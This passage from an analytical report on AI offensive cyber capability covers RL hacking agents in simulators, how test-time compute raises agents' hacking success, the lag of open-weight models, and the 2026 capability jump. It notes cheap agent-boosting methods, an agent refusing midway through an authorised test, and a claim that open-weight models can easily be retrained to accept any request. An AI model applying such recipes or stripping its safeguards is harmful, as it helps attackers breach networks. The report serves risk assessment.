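The agents also had a complete map of the network, but they still did worse as networks grew. With five services, the description of one machine can take 2 × 2 × 3⁵ = 972 values, so each added machine multiplies the number of possible states by 972. The best of the three methods did well with up to 33 machines but worse than random with 43. When Schwartz raised the number of exploitable services on an 18-machine network, the deep version did little better than random. He kept the training time at two minutes throughout,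 so longer training might have helped, but he concluded that his methods would not scale to large networks and large numbers of exploits.

Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) describes CyberBattleSim, a simulator Microsoft released that year. The agent starts with one captured machine and no map of the network, and discovers the other machines as it goes. It can attack the machine it is on, attack another machine remotely, or connect to one with stolen credentials. For each action, the simulator looks up whether the planted weakness applies, how likely the attack is to work and what the agent gains, without running any real attack code.

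In one example network, the best possible attack took about 20 actions. People needed about 50 on their first try, and an agent acting at random took about 500. In a separate test, Q-learning and some other algorithms improved over 50 repeated games, and Q-learning reached human level. Others still performed poorly at the end. Microsoft also found that an agent trained on a network of four machines did very well on one with ten, and vice versa. Both networks had the same basic structure, so this was a fairly easy test of whether the skill carried over.

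Microsoft named two obstacles that a larger training budget might not remove. One was the number of actions available on any computer system. The other was memory, because standard agents had nowhere to store a password they had found. CSET points out that AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, handled a similar problem by using the last eight board positions as input, but an agent in a network already has too much to observe to take in past observations as well.

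Results also depended heavily on the algorithm. *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2024) describes an extended version of Schwartz's simulator with three attack scenarios. A3C, a method that trains a policy alongside estimates of value, solved all three stages of the test. Deep Q-learning failed at every stage, and the table version of Q-learning solved only the first stage, in one scenario.

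All these agents chose among attacks that somebody had already written. The experiments are therefore mainly evidence about movement through a network, and they don't test Wittkotter's claim that reverse engineering is a game an AI can learn.

A supporter of learning from scratch can fairly object that the experiments were tiny. CSET says that in 2020 one of the most advanced tools of this kind available online was still an undergraduate's thesis project, which matches the description of Schwartz's. In a later contest for automatic defenders, the winning entry protected 13 simulated computers with neural networks that had 20,938 parameters in total, compared with 8.2 million for AlphaGo's.

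Simulated practice is cheap, which weakens the objection. CSET timed the contest's simulator at 3.15 milliseconds per action, so 1,000 processors could run a billion actions in under an hour. Many organisations could have afforded that. But a billion actions in a network of 13 abstract machines mostly teach an agent about those machines, and running the simulation for longer doesn't make it more realistic.

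### What failed in the transfer

Researchers can test whether a skill learned in a simulator still works outside it by moving the agent to an emulated network, where virtual machines run real operating systems and attack tools. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group built CybORG partly for this purpose. Baillie, Standen and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *CybORG*. A second paper of the same name, by Standen, Lucas and colleagues (2021), described a version with both a simulator and an emulator.

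*A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) summarises a test in which agents trained in simulation went on to operate professional security tools on virtual machines. About a third of the transfers failed, even though the network was only three machines in a line. The developers later stopped work on the emulator, according to *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024), and their public release contains only the simulator.

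*NASimEmu* (2023) added an emulator to Schwartz's simulator, so that an agent could move between the two without changes to its code. *NASimEmu* also notes that an agent in a real network doesn't know how many machines hold valuable data or where they are, so it can't tell when it has finished. The earlier tests had avoided this difficulty.

Canada's defence research agency tried building the simulator from the target network. *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) describes its system, CyGIL. An agent first acts in an emulated network, and software turns the recorded results into a fast simulator for further training. This resembles MuZero's learned model of a game. Because the simulator uses the same actions and observations as the emulated network, the trained agent can return directly to that network. *Towards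 Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents* (2023), which applied CyGIL to attackers, calls the results preliminary and does not establish how much experience the agent needs in the emulated network. An outside attacker would also need a good copy of the victim's network before training could begin.

*Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements of how trained attackers perform when moved between simulators. Its agent won 99.1% of attacks in Cyberwheel, where it had trained, but only 47.4% in NetSecGame, a simulator with a similar design. Random play won 0.2%. Without any translation between the two simulators' ways of describing a network, a transferred agent won 13.5%.

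The problem was worse in CyberBattleSim, a less similar simulator. Even with hand-written translation, the agent won none of 20 attacks and captured no machines. The numbers it received were in the right format but meant something different, and it did almost nothing in response. Saika and colleagues then trained a neural network to make observations from the two simulators resemble each other, and the agent won all 20 attacks.

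The transfer succeeded, but it relied heavily on hand-written software. The agent only picked which machine to advance against, and the translation layer turned that choice into a specific action. The alignment network also had to learn from observations collected by acting at random in the target simulator. On a defended network, random actions would very likely expose the attacker.

Saika and colleagues left full tests on virtual machines for later. They found that transferred agents chose a fairly similar mix of actions to an agent native to the emulator, but similar proportions of scans and exploits don't show that an attack would succeed. The researchers also list obstacles that simulators leave out: an exploit may not fit the installed version, the result of an action may arrive late or only indirectly, and a service may respond differently each time.

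*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) divides the gap into differences between the simulated and real networks, and errors in how designers turn the job into a learning task. Widely available software can reproduce machines faithfully, so realistic networks are feasible. But a realistic environment also needs ordinary users and an intelligent opponent, whose behaviour strongly affects what the agent learns. The paper is about defenders, but an attacker that has to pass for an ordinary user also needs to train with realistic users and an intelligent opponent.

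### Borrowing knowledge from language models

Some researchers now use language models to supply knowledge that reward alone doesn't. They still want the final agent to be a conventional one, because it is fast and easier to control. Saika and colleagues add that a language-model agent may carry out several steps of an authorised test attack and then suddenly refuse to continue.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) applies this idea to attackers. A language model generates many variations of a practice network, and the agent trains on them to learn to adapt quickly to a new one. The test networks had the same vulnerability as the original but different machine configurations, so the method was aimed at handling configuration changes rather than unfamiliar vulnerabilities.

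Other work uses language models to help defenders. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 help design the rewards for an agent that protects a 15-machine network with decoys. The reward table written by human experts subtracted 20 points for placing a decoy, while one of the new tables added 20. The researchers report that such rewards can produce effective defences, though only against attackers that followed a script. Scores under different reward tables also measure different things, so a higher score doesn't by itself mean a safer network.

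Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the Expert*, kept the original reward and added advice from a language model. Their agent defends a simulated network of 13 machines, with 54 possible actions in one version and 145 in another. Periodically during training, the software gives a small Gemini model some recent moments when an infection spread and prompts it to recommend defensive actions for each machine. If the agent later chooses a recommended action on a newly infected machine, it receives a bonus of at most 0.01. After training, the agent works without the language model.

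The advice made learning faster. In the 145-action version, against an attacker that explores the network broadly, the advised agent's average score after 100,000 steps was −98.8, compared with −139.9 for the same algorithm without advice (scores closer to zero are better). After 300,000 steps the scores were nearly equal, at −28.6 with advice and −30.4 without. Part of the gain may come from a fixed rule rather than the language model, because the rule recommended restoring any newly infected machine that the model's latest advice left out.

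Martinez and colleagues write that an unaided agent spends most of its early training exploring without knowledge, and may never settle on a reasonable policy. This gives considerable support to critics of learning from scratch, since the remedy is knowledge that a language model took from human writing. It doesn't show that such knowledge is indispensable, because the unaided agent nearly caught up with the aided one in their small network, as one would expect where useful rewards are frequent. By the arithmetic above, the same help should matter far more in a long attack with one reward at the end, but these experiments didn't train an agent for such an attack.

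The advice also can't support the 2022 argument in its original form. The models that produced the advice appeared after 2022, and an agent that depends on them has not learned from reward alone.

### What would revive the case

The evidence so far suggests that learning from scratch is not a practical way to build a capable cyberattack agent, but the experiments were too small to rule it out. Convincing evidence that it works would require an agent that starts with random parameters and gets no help from a language model in setting its rewards, creating its practice networks or translating its choices into commands. After training in simulation, the agent would have to break into networks of virtual machines running software its designers had not modelled. It would have to succeed there nearly as often as in the simulator, without a map of the network or a menu of exploits that fit the target.

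Attacks of 20 or 30 dependent steps would be especially informative if the agent were rewarded only at the end, because success would mean it had found a way around the exploration problem. If designers had to reward every step, the agent would be following a route they already knew.

A weaker result could still change the forecast. Researchers could train the same algorithm with 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much practice on increasingly varied networks, then test each agent on emulated networks kept out of training. If success on those networks kept rising, the failures described above would seem to come from too little practice. If success rose only in the simulators, more practice of the same kind would not fix them. The equivalent test of Wittkotter's claim about reverse engineering would be whether an AlphaZero-style program that starts without human code or text can learn to find unknown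 flaws in ordinary commercial software.

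## Whether more compute buys more attack capability

Developers of a language-model agent can spend extra compute on training the model or on letting the trained model work for longer, which is called test-time compute. Test-time compute is much easier to study because a tester can keep the model the same and change only the number of tokens it may use. Comparisons between older and newer models are harder to interpret because the models usually differ in training methods as well as in the size of the training run.

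### The same model with more tokens

Until late 2025, testers had little reason to allow large budgets on hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), many models stopped making progress early because they lost track of what they had done, planned badly or couldn't recover from failures. AISI and Irregular then each ran part of their private tests with much larger budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's harness compressed the record of earlier work to keep long attempts within the model's context window, and Irregular used a similar approach.

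Older and newer models both solved more tasks with the larger budgets, and the newer ones gained more. AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

success rate ≈ a + b · log₂(tokens)

Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about b percentage points. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is 25 times the tokens, or about 4.6 doublings, so b would be about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

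Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose above 10 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded all of these as failures.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a larger group of ten models from April 2025 to April 2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks. The harness reported whether the model had solved the task but gave no hint of partial progress. At 50 million tokens, all ten models were still improving by a lenient standard, with success rates rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

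The researchers also tested five models on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step takeover of a simulated corporate network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Three of the five were still improving at the limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

A tester can use a token budget on one long attempt or several short ones. In AISI's illustration, 50 million tokens could be split into 25 attempts of 2 million each. If each short attempt had a 5% chance of solving any task, 25 attempts would solve 72% of tasks, compared with 30% for one long attempt. But if short attempts always solved the easiest 5% of tasks and never solved the others, 25 attempts would still solve only 5%. Real tasks fall somewhere between these extremes. In tests outside security, McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget helped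 least when the environment preserved the model's changes, as a computer network does.

### From tokens to hours

AISI also converts success rates into time horizons. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes with 80% success. For the leading models, AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

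Suppose the horizon H follows a power law in the number of tokens T, H = c · Tᵏ. Twenty times the tokens gave seven times the horizon, so 20ᵏ = 7 and k = ln 7 / ln 20 ≈ 0.65. Doubling the tokens then multiplies the horizon by 2⁰·⁶⁵ ≈ 1.57.

Two other pairs of measurements give similar values. One comes from AISI's tests of a single recent model, and the other from Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation whose results The Decoder reported in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus measured the horizon at a 50% success rate, so its hours aren't directly comparable with AISI's.

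| Test | Tokens | Horizon | k | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, leading models | 2.5 to 50 million | 2 to 14 hours | 0.65 | 57% |
| AISI, one recent model | 2.5 to 50 million | 40 minutes to 4 hours | 0.60 | 51% |
| Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex | 2 to 10 million | 3.1 to 10.5 hours | 0.76 | 69% |

These calculations don't establish a law, because a power law can be fitted to any two points. AISI's two figures are also consistent with a horizon that reached 14 hours at 20 million tokens and then stopped growing. At 500 million tokens, the power law predicts a horizon of about 62 hours, while the plateau predicts 14. Rounding adds further uncertainty. If "2" could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5 and "14" anything from 13.5 to 14.5, k could be between 0.56 and 0.76.

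The 14-hour figure is also weak in itself. It is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's suite took a human 12 hours when AISI published its doubling times. AISI had also written that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, the newest models succeeded too often for it to calculate their horizons.

Separate evidence indicates that longer tasks need more tokens. For 78 security tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each task with the time a skilled person would need. Tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time, with a lot of variation. By AISI's rough figures, an hour-long task takes an agent millions of tokens and a week's work takes billions. A small token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which makes a model's time horizon look shorter than it is.

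If the proportion were exact and tokens were the only limit, a budget twenty times larger would give a horizon twenty times longer. The leading models' horizon rose only sevenfold. This is probably in part because AISI's comparison uses whichever agent's success took the fewest tokens, while an 80% horizon requires a model to succeed consistently. A larger budget keeps an agent from running out of tokens, but the agent can still fail for other reasons.

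### Successive generations of models

Newer models have improved faster than AISI expected. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the average success rate on apprentice-level security tasks at 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026, it shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI says it can't yet tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

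Leaving out any single model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The newest models' time horizons are harder to estimate because these models solve nearly every task in the test. Only six of AISI's tasks take a human eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. Even with 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. The results put a rough lower limit on these models' time horizons but almost no upper limit.

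The measured rate of progress also depends on the token budget. For models from the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. If the 4.7-month doubling trend were 60% steeper, the horizon would double every 2.9 months. A forecaster who extrapolates from a small-budget test may therefore underestimate both what models can do now and how fast they are improving.

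The simulated networks are a harder test. A newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. These results show that the models can complete these attacks, but ten attempts are too few to rank the two models reliably. The standard 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 88% for 6 successes in 10 attempts, and about 7% to 65% for 3.

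Lyptus Research found a similar trend with different tasks. Its report, *Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons*, used public tests such as Cybench and a new dataset of 291 tasks, whose time estimates ten security professionals helped calibrate. The report found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024 (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 452*). With 2 million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 3.2 hours.

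Over the longer term, the horizon has doubled about every 9.8 months. The Decoder gives the horizon of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, as 30 seconds. Going from 30 seconds to 3.2 hours in about seven years is a 384-fold increase, or 8.6 doublings.

Lyptus's estimate of 5.7 months is close to AISI's 4.7 months, even though the two organisations used different tasks and success rates. But both set small token budgets, so both probably underestimate the pace.

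Absolute horizons vary much more between studies than doubling times do. Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, also found a doubling time of about five months but put the best models' 50% horizon at only six minutes. Going from six minutes to Lyptus's 3.2 hours would take five doublings, or about 25 months at that rate, but the two sets of models were only about eight months apart, so much of the difference must come from the testing methods. In a later note, *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters listed the use of single attempts as a limitation of the earlier work.

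### Why smooth trends don't prove the scaling view

AISI and Lyptus plotted capability against release dates, not against the compute used in training. Two models released six months apart may differ in size, training data, number of practice tasks and technique. The steady growth in these plots could therefore come from one method at increasing scale, as the scaling view predicts, or from a steady supply of new methods that each add a little. The number of transistors on a chip, for example, doubled at regular intervals for decades while engineers kept replacing manufacturing techniques that had reached their limits.

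The trend has also become steeper, which suggests that something besides scale may have changed. AISI dates its 4.7-month trend from late 2024, when reasoning models trained on verifiable rewards appeared. If that training caused the acceleration, the recent growth comes partly from a method that was not yet known in 2022. Developers' increased spending could also explain part of the change. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train several models with the same method but different amounts of compute, then test each one's attack skill.

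Experiments with test-time compute avoid part of this problem because the model stays the same. They are good evidence that models from 2025 and 2026 can complete more attacks on practice targets when given more tokens, using only simple methods such as summarising earlier work and trying again. This supports the claim that scaling up the methods known in 2026 still brings gains.

McFadyen and colleagues' security tests give much less support to the same claim about the methods of 2022, because the oldest model tested was OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025. Models built with the methods of 2022 might have gained far less from 50 million tokens, since many models from before late 2025 stopped improving early.

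Extra tokens also don't fully replace a better model. On the capture-the-flag tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved tasks that older ones couldn't, succeeded more consistently on the tasks they could solve, and used fewer tokens. The first two gains were largest on the hardest tasks. But across its test suites, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

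### Who can afford it

A single attempt is cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average, and every attempt cost less than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from less than $1 on easy tasks to nearly $100 on a few hard ones. Testing is still expensive because estimating a success rate takes many tasks and repeated attempts, while an attacker may need only one success.

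Training a leading model is very expensive, so most attackers depend on models that others have trained. If a model is open-weight, its developer can't monitor or ban attackers who use it.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks it matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Lyptus independently found a lag of 5.7 months for an earlier model, GLM-5. Lyptus also found that the leading models' horizon doubles every 5.7 months, so an open-weight model that far behind would have roughly half their horizon.

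Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, AISI estimated the following costs for a 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network:

| Model | Cost of one attempt | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | Level with GLM-5.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | Level with Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help if the model's failures are partly due to chance, but not if every attempt stops at the same step. AISI used other hosting companies for the open-weight models, so its real costs may have differed from these estimates.

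The lag is also an imperfect guide to when attacks will happen. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the gap between release dates, the time attackers take to switch models, and the time until they carry out an attack. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would appear between August and November 2026. But AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps.

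Some developers still report more modest abilities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates its model's attack ability as "competent but clearly bounded" and in line with comparable open-weight models. According to the report, Beam can help with standard exploits but can't carry out a difficult intrusion from start to finish. This is a developer's assessment of one model, so it doesn't show what the best open-weight models can do.

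For some attackers, privacy may matter more than price. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the risk that a model's provider would expose them had discouraged attackers from using agents. They can run GLM-5.2 privately on eight Nvidia H200 processors, and Saxe expects it would be trivial to train the model to accept any request.

Agents have also reduced the expertise a user needs. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, people without security training struggled with the harder capture-the-flag tasks even with eight hours and a chatbot based on a leading model from August 2025. RAND reports that such users can now solve all of these tasks with publicly available agents.

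### What a small budget can add

An attacker can also improve the agent built around an existing model. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gave an imaginary attacker eight hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia processor, for less than $36. The attacker could not use a stronger model or outside knowledge. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, and the main test was 36 tasks from a contest for high-school students.

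The researchers tried five methods:

- making repeated attempts at the same task
- allowing more rounds of commands in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure
- training the model on its own successful attempts
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow

The original agent solved 58% of the tasks on average in a single attempt. Within the budget, the best methods raised this by more than 40%, to above 81%. Rewriting the instructions worked best, because the agent could learn from its previous failure instead of retrying the same prompt. The comparison slightly favors the methods that use several attempts, since they needed only one success per task while the original score counted single attempts.

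Training the agent for five passes on only 33 successful attempts improved its results on tasks kept out of training. After ten passes, its attempts became less varied, so extra attempts added less.

Repeated attempts also had diminishing returns. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which the chance of at least one success in k attempts approximately follows exp(−c / kᵇ), where c and b are positive constants. As an illustration, if c = 0.545, which matches the agent's 58% success rate in one attempt, and b = 0.5, the success rate rises to about 76% after four attempts and 87% after sixteen. The first three extra attempts add 18 percentage points, and the next twelve add 11.

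All five methods count as engineering or scaling, so the experiment supports the view that attackers can gain a lot without a research breakthrough. But the contest tasks were easy, and the researchers used only small budgets. Their results don't show that the same $36 would help as much against a hardened target.

### Where extra compute stops helping

The benefit of extra tokens varies greatly between fields. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million increased the success rate on a set of difficult mathematics problems by almost 12 percentage points. On a test of medical advice, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points. On a software test, raising it from about 16 million to 30 million also added 0.3 points. Different harnesses might have produced larger gains.

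AISI attributes the pattern to whether an agent can check its own work. An agent can run a program or test an exploit and correct what went wrong, but it can't easily test medical advice. If so, extra tokens should help most with finding flaws and writing exploits, and less with staying hidden, where feedback is scarce.

Even on tasks with clear feedback, making attempts longer eventually raises the cost per success. Irregular calculates this by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. With a very small budget, hardly any attempts succeed, so each success is expensive. The cost falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that can no longer recover. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks.

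Results on The Last Ones may show a similar limit. McFadyen and colleagues found that Mythos Preview's average progress levelled off within 100 million tokens, with some steps still incomplete. AISI had expected models, especially recent ones, to keep improving beyond that budget. Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off, at a much lower point, probably because it lacked the ability to go further.

Starting again may then be more useful than continuing. If each attempt by Mythos Preview has an independent 60% chance of success, two attempts give an 84% chance of at least one success. This works on a simulated network because testers can restore it to its original state. For real targets that can't be reset, Wei and colleagues measure performance by a single attempt. Extra compute can then help an attacker only by preparing the agent beforehand or by making better use of that attempt.

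## What produced the jump in capability in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, was well above existing trends in attack skill, and forecasters disagree about why. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, through its Project Glasswing programme. If the model's results came from ordinary improvements to a general-purpose model, it is the best example yet for the view that scaling is enough. But other developers may not be able to match it just by spending more if Anthropic needed a technique that nobody else had.

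### How large the jump was

Most direct comparisons of Claude Mythos Preview are with Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. In one, each model tried several hundred times to write working exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox. In the other, the models looked for ways to crash about 1,000 open-source projects from about 7,000 starting points. The researchers graded the worst crash in each case on a five-level scale, where the top level means complete control of the program.

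*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds results from ExploitGym, a test of 898 known flaws with a two-hour limit and security defences switched off. AISI compared the two models on The Last Ones, its simulated takeover of a corporate network.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes at the two lowest levels, open-source projects | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
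| Complete control of a program, same projects | 0 | 10 |
| Working exploits, Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitGym flaws exploited | 15 | 157 |
| Average steps completed, The Last Ones | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

Mythos Preview caused about twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6 but wrote at least ten times as many working exploits. A moderate improvement in the underlying skills could produce both results, because an exploit needs many steps to go right. If an exploit takes 20 steps in a row and the model's chance of getting each one right rises from 76% to 95%, its chance of finishing rises from 0.4% to 36%. That is a nearly ninetyfold increase, about the same as the increase on the Firefox flaws. The calculation is only an illustration, because real agents can repair some of their mistakes.

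Better software around the model can't explain what it found, because Carlini and colleagues used the same simple harness as in their earlier searches for flaws. Memorization can't explain it either, because many of the flaws were previously unknown. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives the best independent estimate of the jump. Epoch combined about fifteen security tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so the model was almost certainly ahead of the trend.

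Those tests mostly measure exploit development. Epoch AI found it much less clear that Mythos Preview was a large advance in discovering flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The main question is therefore why the model became so much better at exploiting flaws.

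### Three explanations

Anthropic attributes the jump to general training. Carlini and colleagues write that the company did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these abilities, and describe them as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They add that the same improvements made the model better at fixing flaws. The scaling view predicts this result, and *AI 2027* had described the same thing happening to its fictional Agent-1.

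The word "explicitly" leaves some room for doubt. A company could train a model to find and repair flaws, or include some capture-the-flag tasks among many thousands of programming exercises, and still truthfully say that it hadn't explicitly trained the model to write browser exploits.

Sceptics suspect that Anthropic did train the model directly on attack tasks, using reinforcement learning. They point out that success in hacking is easy to check and that there is a huge amount of free software to practise on. Anthropic already had practice environments for programming, and it could turn security exercises from its years of safety testing into training tasks. In 2025, models had improved sharply at mathematics and programming contests after developers trained them on similar problems. The inference is reasonable given how other skills improved, but it isn't based on inside information.

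Anthropic may also have used a new, undisclosed technique, but there is no public evidence of one. Some commentators guessed that the model had an unusual architecture because it did surprisingly well on a test of tracing connections through a very long text. Training on similar exercises would explain that score just as well.

| Explanation | Other skills | Other developers | The same model trained without security exercises |
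|---|---|---|---|
| General training | Programming and reasoning improve by a similar amount | Catch up as their general models improve | Keeps most of its attack skill |
| Training on attack tasks | Improve much less than attack skill | Catch up once they have good exercises, perhaps with smaller models | Loses most of its attack skill |
| Undisclosed technique | Probably improve too, depending on the technique | Stay behind until they discover the technique or learn of it | Keeps most of its attack skill |

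General training and training on attack tasks both use methods known in 2026, so a breakthrough could have been necessary only if the jump depended on an undisclosed technique. The dispute between Anthropic and the sceptics is therefore mainly about how quickly other developers can match the capability. If the sceptics are right, good training exercises are scarcer than computing power, and a developer could train an existing open-weight model to a similar level. Some sceptics expected that to happen within a year.

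### An earlier jump at OpenAI

OpenAI's models made a comparable jump in 2025, and the company has disclosed more about how it trained them. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), scores on capture-the-flag tasks rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes training the model on a broad range of tasks, including software engineering, mathematics, research and computer use. The model was also the first that OpenAI had trained to summarise its own earlier work when its context filled up, so that it could keep working on a task for millions of tokens. OpenAI credits this ability, called compaction, with better results in security. Compaction can't explain the whole rise, because GPT-5-Codex, an intermediate model without that training, had already scored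 50%.

The 27% probably understates what GPT-5 could do. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered it in elite capture-the-flag contests, and in one of the hardest it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human entrants. The contest used different tasks and a different set-up, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that some of the improvement came from better use of abilities the model already had.

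OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes GPT‑5.3‑Codex, released in February 2026, as the first model the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". If so, the earlier rise to 76% came from other training.

The direct training seems to have made little difference to the model's best results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports "no material change in peak CTF performance" compared with the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex. On a test of attacking web applications, the score rose only from 87% to 90%.

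The launch announcement, by contrast, reports that the capture-the-flag score rose from 67.4% to 77.6%. The system card counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, while the announcement may count single attempts, which would explain its lower scores. If so, the training made the model more reliable without enabling it to solve new kinds of task, a pattern *DeepSeekMath* also reported in mathematics. Even this gain may not have come from security training, because the model's score on a general test of command-line work rose by more, from 64.0% to 77.3%.

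The best public evidence for Anthropic's explanation comes from a competitor, OpenAI. Its general training produced a large rise in attack skill, and its first acknowledged attempt to train that skill directly added little. But OpenAI has not said how much direct training it did, and a small trial would be weak evidence about the effect of a large one. OpenAI's description also covers only finding flaws, whereas Mythos Preview improved most at exploiting them.

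### GPT-5.5 and the case for a secret technique

OpenAI's next leading model, GPT-5.5, matched Mythos Preview on some tests within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports these success rates on AISI's expert-level tasks:

| Model | Developer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 71.4% |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 52.4% |
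| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 48.6% |

The difference between the top two models is too small to mean much. AISI first reported a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview, so its figure for that one model changed between reports by more than the 2.8 points separating the two models. The models were also close on The Last Ones. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10.

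A leading model takes months to develop, so OpenAI could not have built GPT-5.5 in response to Anthropic's announcement. When two companies reach similar results independently and almost at the same time, the most likely causes are ones they share, such as larger budgets, better general training and similar practice tasks. Both could have found the same secret technique, or an employee could have taken it from one company to the other, but neither is needed to explain these results.

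GPT-5.5 is less useful for telling whether general training or training on attack tasks produced the jump. OpenAI had begun training directly on security by February, and may have done much more of it for GPT-5.5. AISI also left the question open, saying only that further increases could follow quickly if attack skill was a by-product of broader progress.

The two models were also less closely matched than those scores suggest. Some of the first comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI distinguishes from the much stronger version that Project Glasswing participants received in April. Many also used tests on which both models were already near the maximum score. Harder tests showed a larger gap. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of one to five months, compared with seven months for the April version of Mythos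 Preview.

Anthropic therefore had an advantage of about four months that GPT-5.5 doesn't explain. It could have come from a secret technique, a larger training run or a better set of exercises. By September, OpenAI had rated its own GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level, mainly because of its exploits. If Anthropic had a technique that its rivals could not do without, they should have remained behind.

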